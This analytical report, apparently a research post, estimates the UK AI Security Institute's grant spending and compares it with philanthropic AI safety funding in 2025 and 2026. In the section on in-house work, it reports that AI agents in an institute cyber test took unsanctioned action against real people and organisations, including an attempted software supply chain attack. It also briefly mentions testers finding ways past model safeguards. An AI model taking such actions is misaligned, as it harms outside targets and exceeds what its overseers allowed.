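The institute's three grant programmes have £40.5 million in announced funding: £8.5 million for the Systemic Safety Grants, £5 million for the Challenge Fund and £27 million for the Alignment Project. That total covers several years and includes other funders' money, so dividing it by the £66 million budget for 2025-26, which gives 61%, greatly overstates the share of the budget that goes to grants.

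Official and press descriptions make it easy to mistake the coalition's grant money for the institute's own. The AI Security Institute lists its ability to "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants alongside its yearly budget, although that was the whole coalition's total when the Alignment Project began. Cummings (2026) explains that other funders contributed to the £27 million awarded, but the article's headline, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, names only the institute.

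The first of three steps towards a better estimate is to subtract the £4.5 million for later phases of the Systemic Safety Grants, because there is no sign that those phases ran. That leaves £36 million.

The second step is to remove the co-funders' money. The institute's own share of the Alignment Project was probably between £3.5 million and £14.5 million. The high estimate uses £14.5 million and assumes that the institute awarded all of the £4 million in Systemic Safety Grants and the £5 million in the Challenge Fund. The low estimate uses £3.5 million and assumes that the 20 systemic projects received £150,000 each on average and that the Challenge Fund made only ten grants of £200,000. On these assumptions, the institute's own grants total between £8.5 million and £23.5 million.

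The last step is to spread the grants over the years in which recipients are paid. The systemic projects ran for a year from February 2025. The calculation assumes that the Challenge Fund's projects ran for a year from October 2025, and that the Alignment Project's began in mid-February 2026. The alignment projects last two years in the low estimate and one year in the high estimate, which means nearly all the money is paid before April 2027 in the high estimate.

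| Grants paid, £ million | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High estimate** | | | | | |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Challenge Fund | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Alignment Project | 0.0 | 1.8 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| All grants | 0.6 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| **Low estimate** | | | | | |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
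| Challenge Fund | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Alignment Project | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| All grants | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The best period for comparison is 2025-26 and 2026-27 together, since the institute's budget for 2024-25 is unknown. The institute had about £69 million in 2025-26, after the revision, and £60 million in 2026-27, for a total of about £129 million.

| 2025-26 and 2026-27 | Low estimate | High estimate |
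|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | £6.5 million | £22.9 million |
| Budget | £129 million | £129 million |
| Share granted out | 5% | 18% |
| Grants and research contracts | £11.8 million | £28.2 million |
| Share including contracts | 9% | 22% |

The contracts in the table are with Rethink Priorities and RAND Europe. The calculation assumes that the institute pays for both in full by March 2027, and any contracts missing from the list would raise the share further. For work in 2024-25, the institute agreed to pay Smarter Society and Faculty £2.6 million under contracts, more than four times what the systemic projects are likely to have received in grants by the end of March 2025.

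A measure of how much the institute supports outside work should include contracts, because a research organisation can pay the same people with a contract or a grant. Grants alone are the better measure of how much independent research the institute pays for, because grant recipients propose their own research and keep the rights to it, whereas the institute decides what a contractor studies.

The share of the budget that goes to grants is probably above 10%, because the Alignment Project figure is more likely to be in the upper half of its range. The share would rise to 23%, above the high estimate, if the institute also provided the £6.4 million in the project's total that has no named source, and if recipients are paid by March 2027. It would be lower if UKRI paid for some of the Systemic Safety Grants itself, or if some of the October Budget's £120 million arrived before April 2027.

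The share going to grants is likely to fall after that. The two older programmes have closed, and the institute has not opened a second round of the Alignment Project. Even if the institute's £14.5 million all went to two-year projects, only about £6.3 million would be paid out in 2027-28. By 2028-29, the institute would pay almost nothing in grants unless it started a new programme.

Between £20 million and £32 million of the £60 million budget for 2026-27 remains unexplained. The central estimate for pay is £22 million, grants are between £3 million and £15 million, and the known contracts come to about £3 million if the Rethink Priorities contract lasts two years. Much of the unexplained money could be for tokens, rented computers and secure systems for dangerous tests, or for more staff than the estimate assumes.

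### The case for in-house work

Access to unreleased models is the main reason to keep money in-house. A minister told the House of Lords in 2026 that developers give the institute early access because they respect it. That respect depends on having staff who can find problems the developers have missed. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute's tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses, including new ways to get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. Adam Beaumont is the institute's director, so he has an interest in presenting its work well, but the companies have continued to work with it.

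The Commons science committee made a similar argument in May 2024. Research Professional News reported that the committee was worried about the institute's lack of access to future models and wanted the next government to help the institute recruit the staff it needed.

This argument has limits, because outside organisations can also test unreleased models if developers trust them. The institute already relies on contractors for some of its cyber work. It could give more organisations access under confidentiality agreements, although each one would increase the risk of a leak.

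Secrecy is a stronger argument for in-house work on some subjects. In a letter to the chair of the same committee, Kyle (2025) named chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime among the institute's main concerns. If a university got a working weapon recipe from a chatbot, it could not openly publish the recipe and might lack a secure place to store it. Civil servants can also compare test results with secret intelligence about what criminals or hostile states are trying to do. Beaumont used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer expected his appointment to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies.

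Even inside the institute, not everyone can do secret work. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but the highest security clearance usually requires having lived in the UK for ten years. AISI recruits researchers from around the world, so many of them cannot get that clearance.

In-house teams are also faster. The systemic projects started more than eight months after ministers announced the grants, and the Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to its first awards. According to AISI, the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. By the time a grant to test a particular model began, the developer could have replaced that model. The institute's own staff can start as soon as they get access to a model, and can move to a different problem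 the next week.

Dangerous tests can still go wrong in-house. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack, which involves tampering with a program that other people will install. AISI has since tightened its security. The incident weakens any claim that government is automatically the safest place for such tests, but it is also a reason not to spread them across dozens of universities, which would each have to build and pay for similar protections.

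### The case for granting more

Much of the work on AI safety doesn't require secret information or unreleased models. Mathematicians can use public information to look for ways to prove that a system is safe, and economists can use it to study the system's incentives. The arguments about access and clearance hardly apply to them. A professor is also unlikely to give up a permanent post to join the civil service, but may well take a grant to spend a year on alignment.

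Grants can build lasting capacity. A university that hires a researcher in a new field may later offer courses and train doctoral students, some of whom could then work for the institute. Beaumont accepts the general point and writes that AI security "cannot be solved by one organisation". He also reports that the institute's programmes attracted thousands of proposals in 2025, far more than it could fund. Some were surely weak, but 62 proposals shortlisted for the Systemic Safety Grants alone were unsuccessful.

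Grants may be cheaper as well. One million pounds pays for about seven researchers at the institute's Level 5 for a year, or for five grants of £200,000, each enough for perhaps two university researchers, or ten in total. University salaries are lower, and many of those researchers would be less experienced. The institute also has to spend staff time choosing and supervising projects, which reduces the saving.

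The other main argument for grants is that outside researchers are more independent of government. The institute's staff are civil servants, so they may find it hard to publish research that criticises the government's own use of AI or its agreements with technology companies. University researchers can do so more freely. They can also check the institute's work, and few people could do that if it employed nearly all the experts in the field.

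Parliament should provide some of that scrutiny but has had trouble doing so. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that its request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. This could have been a scheduling mistake during the break-up of DSIT rather than an attempt to avoid questions.

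However, grants make research only partly independent of the institute. The institute chooses the projects, and in two of its three programmes its staff help applicants write their proposals. A researcher who hopes for another grant also has a reason not to offend the institute. Longer grants would help, and so would letting a body such as UKRI, which already has reviewers, make the final choice.

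The best division of the budget therefore depends on which work the institute wants to fund. It has good reasons to do urgent tests of unreleased models itself, but much weaker reasons to keep long-term alignment research in-house. The £120 million from the October Budget would make it easier to pay for both. A quarter of that would provide £30 million for grants, more than the whole coalition made available in the first round of the Alignment Project.

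## How much do philanthropic funders give to AI safety each year?

Philanthropic funders awarded between about $490 million and $610 million to AI safety in 2025, and between about $670 million and $1.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 range is wide because several large funders have announced sums without naming the recipients. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, accounted for roughly 70% of the 2025 total.

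### Annual giving by funder

The table uses funders' own figures where possible. The rest come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a website where donors fund charitable projects. Most figures are amounts awarded rather than amounts paid out. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

| Funder, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to October | What the figures count |
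|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | – | 168 | 351 | 352 in August alone | Technical research, security, training and field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | Under about 30 | Over 60 | – | AI safety grants it directs for other donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 | All causes, mostly AI: research, policy and training |
| Macroscopic | – | – | 30 | – | Misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare |
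| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | – | About 15 | About 25 | Urgent gaps of any kind (Manifund's estimates) |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | 10 | – | Technical research, mainly at universities |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | – | – | 7 | – | All its listed grants |
| Manifund | – | – | 6 | 7 | Projects of any kind |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 5–6 | 5–6 | 1.2 | 0.7–1.5 | Research, governance and field-building, often by individuals |
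| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | 0 | No list of grants | AI resilience, including biosecurity and cyber security |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | – | Over 60 "mobilized" | Safety and governance work in Europe and Asia |

The figures for Coefficient come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). There is no comparable figure for 2023. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) put the organisation's giving at more than $750 million a year, but that included causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. Open Philanthropy's AI programme had given more than $450 million in total by early 2025, according to its web page *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Coefficient's awards in 2025 alone came to more than three-quarters of that sum, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

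Four of the funders have figures for both 2024 and 2025. Together they gave at most about $245 million in 2024 and nearly $450 million in 2025. Most of the increase came from Coefficient.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises wealthy donors on grants, and until 2026 the investor Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in each round. Evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at every organisation that applies. The donor decides how much to trust each evaluator, and software combines these judgements into recommended grants. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommended grants. About $9.7 million of that depended on the recipients finding matching money elsewhere, so the amount paid may be lower.

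SFF also funds other causes, such as biosecurity and longevity research. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates the AI share at about $29.4 million, or 86%, based on the websites of 89 recipients. Counting only recipients that clearly worked mainly on AI gave $28.2 million, and adding those that did some AI work gave $30.6 million. The range is narrow, so the counting method probably doesn't matter much.

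Longview advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. According to Manifund, a staff member put Longview's 2025 giving for AI at $60 million. The $75 million figure that also appears for that year covers all of Longview's giving, including its work on nuclear weapons.

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave its $10 million to 27 research projects. It later chose another 21 but did not publish the total funding for them. FLI, which campaigns on AI risks and also makes grants, listed eight grants for 2025. The largest were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. FLI's giving is broad, and included $1 million to the creative platform HITRECORD.

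The LTFF was small, but it supported individual researchers and new groups that larger funders might overlook. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, then 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had not published any grants by November.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $12 million, $46 million or $168 million in 2024

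In July 2025, Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had funded about $12 million of "technical alignment and oversight projects" in 2024. Coefficient's own figures for that year are much higher. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for technical AI safety, and the later post reports $168 million for a wider group of activities.

| What the figure counts, $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
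|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment and oversight projects (Transformer) | 12 | – |
| Technical AI safety (Coefficient Giving) | 46 | 157 |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building (Coefficient Giving) | 168 | 351 |
| Public grants from two Coefficient funds (Manifund) | – | 409 |

All three figures for 2024 could be right, because alignment and oversight are only part of technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for better tests of what AI models can do, and Transformer may have left such work out. Transformer did not list the grants it counted, so readers cannot check. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder, though a low estimate does not make Open Philanthropy look more generous.

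Timing may also explain some of the gap. Funders often publish grants months after making them, and *Historical EA funding data* (2025) warns that figures for recent years are very sensitive to this delay. An analyst who searched a grant database in July 2025 could have missed awards from late 2024.

Including security and field-building (training people and helping new organisations start) raises the total from $46 million to $168 million. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, and some of its former students work at government institutes. This work is not itself alignment research, but it affects how many people can do that research later.

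Open Philanthropy may have given more than $168 million to AI safety in 2024. It also funded AI policy, which Coefficient does not mention in its description of the $168 million total.

The $12 million is a reasonable estimate of Coefficient's spending on one kind of research in one year, but a poor measure of the funder's size, since it was 7% of the wider total for 2024. It was also badly out of date by 2025, because Coefficient had more than tripled its technical giving. Coefficient attributes the rise partly to a large call for proposals and a faster approval process.

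### What the grant database leaves out

Coefficient's public database gives a higher total for 2025 than its post does. Manifund added the database's $324.3 million for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund to its $85.0 million for the GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks, and got $409 million. That total probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI.

But the database also omits grants. In 2026 it was missing Coefficient's largest ever AI safety award, $160 million to Resolution. Resolution is a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. The database was also missing more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These three awards total at least $240 million, compared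 with the $287 million that the two funds listed for the year so far.

The database's entries also change. The 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund, for example, fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million over two weeks in late September 2026. Manifund suspects that Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

Large multi-year awards can also make giving look higher in one year than in the next. The $70 million for Redwood covers two years, and Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI covers three, but both count in full towards 2026.

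Coefficient has also begun to invest in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Manifund says these investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. They may be hard to classify, since the money funds AI or biosecurity work but the shares go to a malaria charity.

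Outside databases don't solve these problems. Manifund also runs Trace, which tracks $3.5 billion of grants, but AI assigns most of its subject labels and some of its totals are guesses. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists $25 million for 2026, while the full-year estimate in Manifund's bulletin is $40 million. The fund has about one full-time worker and does not publish annual totals.

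### New donors in 2025 and 2026

The **OpenAI Foundation**, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second-largest funder. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published the recipients by 1 November. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026.

It is unclear how much of this will count as AI safety, because the resilience programme covers biosecurity, cyber security and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The foundation's total for all causes is larger. By late September it had announced commitments of $815 million, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million.

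Macroscopic and Astralis are also growing quickly. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, though this includes money for animal welfare and other causes. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors. By August, it had "mobilized" over $60 million in 2026 and aimed to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. It did not say whether "mobilized" means money raised, money awarded or both.

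Some of the new funds only distribute money from existing donors. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its donors include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money already supports Coefficient. Moskovitz also joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and provided $29.0 million of the $63.1 million it recommended. His contribution largely explains why the round grew so much; the fund had expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million.

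BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gave out about $9 million in small grants in the first ten months of 2026. Coefficient had promised it $25.6 million over three years. Adding Coefficient's award to BlueDot's grants could count some of the same money twice.

In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, mainly for individuals and young organisations. His GTR AI Safety Fund has not yet published any totals. Such promises do not always lead to grants. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had followed through.

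**Gifts from Anthropic shareholders** are harder to count. Manifund lists organisations that make or recommend grants, so it has no separate entry for shareholders. A shareholder's gift through Longview would count towards Longview's total, but a direct gift to a research group would not appear. Some funds also refuse this money. Astralis, for instance, does not accept donations from employees of major AI companies.

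Funders expect much more money from new donors. Coefficient is preparing for "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding", but does not know its size or timing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a similar prediction and argues that the field has too few organisations to use the money. These are predictions by grantmakers with an interest in growth, so they do not belong in a total of awards.

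In October 2026, NVIDIA committed to support research in the UK on the safety and security of AI agents with computing resources it valued at $250 million over five years. The totals here exclude this because it is in-kind support from a company.

### How much the field depends on one funder

Coefficient gave about six times as much to AI safety in 2025 as Longview, the next largest funder. Its share was about 64% to 74%, depending on the estimates used.

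Coefficient itself gets most of its money from one source, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 other donors provided more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed across all causes. Coefficient does not report this split for AI alone. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* described working with other donors as a long-held ambition that the organization had only begun to carry out at scale in 2024.

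According to Coefficient Giving, many of its main recipients want less than half of their income to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures, which limits how much they can accept from it. If a research group keeps Good Ventures' share just below half, a $1 million gift from another donor lets it accept almost $1 million more from Good Ventures. The new gift can therefore increase the group's funding by nearly twice the amount given.

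SFF uses the same idea more formally, through matching pledges. Under these, it pays a recipient only when other donors give, at rates such as 50 cents or three dollars for each outside dollar. One aim is to make recipients less dependent on SFF.

A dominant funder's opinions and staffing affect the whole field. An organisation that Coefficient rejects has few other places to ask for tens of millions of dollars. Coefficient says that its main constraint is its grantmakers' time, so even good proposals may have to wait. But a large funder can also pay for projects that smaller ones could not support, and it can move fast. Coefficient approved the grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after its first conversation about it.

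Coefficient's plans can also change quickly. In March 2026 its chief executive, Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise much that year. By September Coefficient was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, almost three times its 2025 total. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient counts biosecurity separately.

### Low and high totals for 2025 and 2026

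The table below adds up giving by the funders with usable figures. For 2025, the low estimate uses Coefficient's own total and counts only the SFF grants that clearly went to AI. The high estimate uses Coefficient's public database and the totals for all causes at SFF and Longview. It also includes $20 million for Astralis, which raised and distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. This assumes that those months included all of 2025.

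The estimates for 2026 need more assumptions:

- **Low estimate:** Coefficient's total is the sum of its public grants and the three large awards missing from the database. Longview and Macroscopic continue at their 2025 pace, and 86% of SFF's money goes to AI. The 21 newer Schmidt projects receive as much on average as the first 27, about $370,000 each. Funders that have published neither awards nor a clear total count as zero.
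- **High estimate:** Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic have awarded ten-twelfths of what they aimed to give in the full year. For Longview, that uses a $200 million target that it has since removed from its website. Schmidt has awarded the same proportion of Manifund's estimate for the year, and FLI has continued at its 2025 pace. The sums announced by the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and Lightcone Commons all count in full.

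| $ million | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2026 to October, low | 2026 to October, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 409 | 527 | 833 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 75 | 50 | 167 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 30 | 25 | 83 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 28 | 35 | 54 | 64 |
| Astralis Foundation | 0 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
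| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 0 | 13 | 0 | 22 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 8 | 17 |
| Future of Life Institute | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **493** | **606** | **672** | **1,445** |

The high estimates exclude the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants through Manifund because they are already in Manifund's row. Other money may still be counted twice, including the BlueDot grants and some foundations' gifts to the Alignment Project. Both estimates omit direct gifts from individuals and any Coefficient grants that are in neither the database nor Coefficient's announcements.

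The 2025 totals are fairly reliable because the high estimate is only about 23% above the low one and most of the money comes from a funder that publishes its own figures. The high total for 2026 is much less reliable. About $410 million of the gap between the two 2026 totals comes from targets and announcements by Longview, Macroscopic, the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and Lightcone Commons. Another $306 million depends on how much of its planned $1 billion Coefficient had committed by the end of October.

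## How do the institute's sums compare with philanthropic ones?

The institute's whole budget for 2025-26 equalled 15% to 19% of what philanthropic funders awarded to AI safety in 2025. Its grants alone equalled 1% to 5%. For alignment research the range is 3% to 47%, too wide to be much use, because neither the institute nor the funders publish the figures needed for a closer comparison. Public money has made the field as a whole less dependent on a few donors, but it has done little for researchers who need grants.

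### The three comparisons

All conversions here use $1.34 to the pound, the rate at which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million in the October 2026 Budget to $161 million. Conversions from July 2025 and February 2026 give almost the same rate, so one rate works for the whole period.

The institute's financial year and the philanthropic calendar year overlap by nine months. In each row, the low ratio is the lowest figure for the institute divided by the highest for philanthropy, and the high ratio is the highest figure for the institute divided by the lowest for philanthropy. For the whole budget, for example, the low ratio is $88 million divided by $606 million.

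| Comparison | Institute, £ million | Institute, $ million | Philanthropic funders, $ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget (allocated) against all grants (awarded) | 66–69 | 88–92 | 493–606 | 15–19% |
| Grants against grants (awarded) | 5.5–19.5 | 7–26 | 493–606 | 1–5% |
| Alignment grants against alignment grants (awarded) | 3.5–14.5 | 5–19 | 41–167 | 3–47% |

### Why the budget comparison flatters the institute

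Only the budget comparison puts the institute at 15% or more even on the low estimate. It compares the full cost of a government laboratory with the money that funders give to others. The institute's figure includes salaries, tokens, contracts and tests done for ministers. The philanthropic figure leaves out the funders' own running costs, such as pay for the 70 full-time staff who, by Manifund's count, work on AI safety at Coefficient Giving.

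The comparison is still useful for judging how much research and testing the money supports, since grants also pay for salaries and computers, only at other organisations. For that purpose, it is reasonable to count a researcher at the institute and a researcher at a non-profit in the same way. But a university team can't apply for the money the institute spends on its own staff.

The 15% to 19% range also holds only if the institute spent its full allocation. If it spent only £41 million, the lowest figure DSIT's accounts suggest, the ratio could be as low as 9%.

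### Grants against grants

Philanthropic funders mostly publish what they award, so the fair comparison is with what the institute awarded. In 2025-26, it awarded an assumed £2 million to £5 million through the Challenge Fund and £3.5 million to £14.5 million as its own share of the Alignment Project. This excludes the Systemic Safety Grants, whose projects started in February 2025, before the financial year began.

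The institute's payments to researchers in 2025-26 were lower, at between £3.7 million and £7.7 million. Comparing those payments with philanthropic awards would be unfair to the institute, because many philanthropic awards also cover several years. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, a copy of a grant notice from September 2025, records a three-year grant of $28.7 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. The full sum counts as awarded in 2025, but if Coefficient pays in equal yearly instalments, FAR.AI would have received at most $9.6 million of it that year.

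Coefficient seems to pay some large grants in yearly instalments. *Support us*, the donations page of the research organisation Epoch AI, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient awarded it over three years.

The ratio depends heavily on the choice of year. The coalition behind the Alignment Project announced its awards on 20 February 2026, within the institute's financial year but seven weeks after the philanthropic year ended. For calendar 2025, the institute's awards would consist of the Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund, which total between £5 million and £9 million, and the ratio would be 1% to 2%.

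The percentage could also be higher than 5%. If the institute provided the £6.4 million of Alignment Project funding that has no named source, its awards in 2025-26 would reach £25.9 million, or 7% of the low philanthropic total.

### Taking foundation money out of the Alignment Project

The ratios above use only the institute's own share of the Alignment Project. Using the full £27 million ($36 million) would credit the institute with other funders' money, including some from foundations. Money from Schmidt Sciences, for example, would be counted twice, as both philanthropic and institute funding.

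The coalition's four philanthropic funders have not published their contributions, so the correction relies on assumptions. The larger correction in the table assumes that the two funders present at the launch gave £1 million each, and that the two that joined in February 2026 gave all of the £6.4 million that has no named source.

| £ million | Larger correction | No correction |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project total | 27.0 | 27.0 |
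| Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund and Renaissance Philanthropy | −6.4 | 0.0 |
| Public and company money | 18.6 | 27.0 |

The true correction is probably nearer the middle. The total must include some foundation money, but £6.4 million would be more than half of what the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave in all of 2025, and Renaissance Philanthropy may only be handling OpenAI's grant.

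The foundations' money should stay in the philanthropic totals because the foundations chose to give it. Some of it may be missing, because the $10 million counted for Schmidt Sciences went to that organisation's own programme. But adding the whole £8.4 million would raise the low philanthropic total by only about 2%.

The AI Safety Fund creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because it mixes company money with philanthropic gifts that may already be in the donors' own figures. The philanthropic totals here therefore leave it out. The fund has raised over $10 million since late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its donors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn.

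### Alignment against alignment

Nobody publishes a total for philanthropic grants to alignment research in 2025. The closest figure is Coefficient's $157 million for technical AI safety, which is a broader category.

The high estimate counts all $157 million as alignment funding and adds the $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, for a total of $167 million. It leaves out the smaller funders but includes a lot of research that isn't alignment, so it is probably too high.

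The low estimate uses 2024 figures. Transformer counted about $12 million of Open Philanthropy grants for alignment and oversight that year, which is 26% of the $46 million that Coefficient reports for technical AI safety. If the share was the same in 2025, Coefficient gave about $41 million to alignment. This is probably too low, because Transformer's count may have been incomplete.

The institute's share of the Alignment Project was worth between $5 million and $19 million, or 3% to 47% of what philanthropic funders gave. The ratio would reach 47% only if the institute provided nearly all of the launch money and philanthropic funders gave only $41 million. Both are unlikely, especially together. It seems more likely that the institute's share was in the upper half of its range, which would make the ratio at least 7%.

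The Alignment Project matters more in a count of alignment money from sources other than philanthropists. Its £18.6 million to £27 million from governments and companies ($25 million to $36 million) equals between 15% and 88% of the philanthropic sum. Some of it may be computing credits, and much of it came from companies that build AI models.

### Two reactions to the £15 million

The government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer called the money "a meaningful addition to the ecosystem" because it was more than the $12 million that Open Philanthropy had given to alignment and oversight the year before. An online commenter thought the sum didn't look very large, and presumed it was less than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year.

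Both were right about the comparison they chose. Transformer compared the fund with one kind of research, and the commenter compared it with the whole of AI safety. The figures that Coefficient has since published show how much the choice matters:

| Open Philanthropy's awards in 2024 | $ million | £15 million ($20 million) as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and oversight (Transformer's count) | 12 | 167% |
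| Technical AI safety | 46 | 43% |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 12% |

The commenter gave no figure, but the guess holds up against both of Coefficient's totals.

Transformer's comparison fits the fund's purpose better, because the Alignment Project pays for alignment and not for security or training programmes. But the £15 million is a coalition's announced total for grants that could last two years, while Open Philanthropy's $12 million is one funder's awards in a single year. The institute's own share of the £15 million was worth between $5 million and $19 million, so it may have provided less than Open Philanthropy.

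Transformer also pointed out that the £15 million was small compared with another public project, the £59 million ($79 million) Safeguarded AI programme at the research agency ARIA. The institute's grants may therefore not be the largest source of British public money for this kind of research.

### How the ratios could change from 2027

Philanthropic giving grew so fast in 2026 that the institute's budget has already fallen relative to it. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. If the other funders keep to the low estimate for the first ten months, the year's total will be about $1.2 billion. In the summer, Manifund's estimates for individual funders came to about $1.8 billion, although that included $350 million for Longview, which Manifund calculated by doubling the growth in the first half of the year. The institute's £60 million for 2026-27 is worth $80 million,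 so its budget would equal 4% to 7% of philanthropic grants.

The £120 million could reverse part of that fall. It would raise the 2027-28 budget to £100 million if spread evenly over three years, or to £120 million if spread evenly over two. The table compares both budgets with three possible levels of philanthropic giving in 2027: the middle of the 2025 range and the two totals for 2026.

| Institute's budget, 2027-28 | Philanthropy at $550 million | At $1.2 billion | At $1.8 billion |
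|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million ($80 million), nothing extra | 15% | 7% | 4% |
| £100 million ($134 million) | 24% | 11% | 7% |
| £120 million ($161 million) | 29% | 13% | 9% |

On these assumptions, the institute would compare better with philanthropic funders than it did in 2025-26 only if their giving fell sharply. That could happen, because several of the large awards in 2026 cover two or three years, so the same recipients may need less in 2027. But the OpenAI Foundation was only starting to make grants in 2026, and Coefficient expects more new donors.

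If only grants are counted, the extra money may not change the comparison. Without a new programme, the institute's awards in 2027-28 could be zero. If it gave away a quarter of the £120 million over three years, that would be £10 million a year, or about 1% of philanthropic grants at the 2026 level. Giving away all of it would raise that to 3–4%, still within the range for 2025-26.

### Has public money ended the dependence on a few donors?

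Many of the field's main donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Coefficient grew out of a partnership between the foundation Good Ventures and GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The Long-Term Future Fund began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The government institute's budget of £66 million has not necessarily ended the field's reliance on such funders.

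Based on the low estimates of total funding for 2025, Coefficient awarded 71% of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Adding the institute's grants to the pool reduces that share only slightly, to between 68% and 70%. Adding the institute's whole budget reduces it to 60%, but the institute spends most of that budget on its own work.

The same pattern appears in the finances of individual research groups. *Support us* lists nearly $48 million from Coefficient to Epoch AI since June 2022. In October 2026, Coefficient gave Epoch AI $22.7 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $451,000, about 2% as much.

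FAR.AI presents its own funding as more diverse. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. But if the $30 million includes the $28.7 million in the grant notice, nearly all of the money came from Coefficient, and the list of supporters gives little indication of what would happen if Coefficient left.

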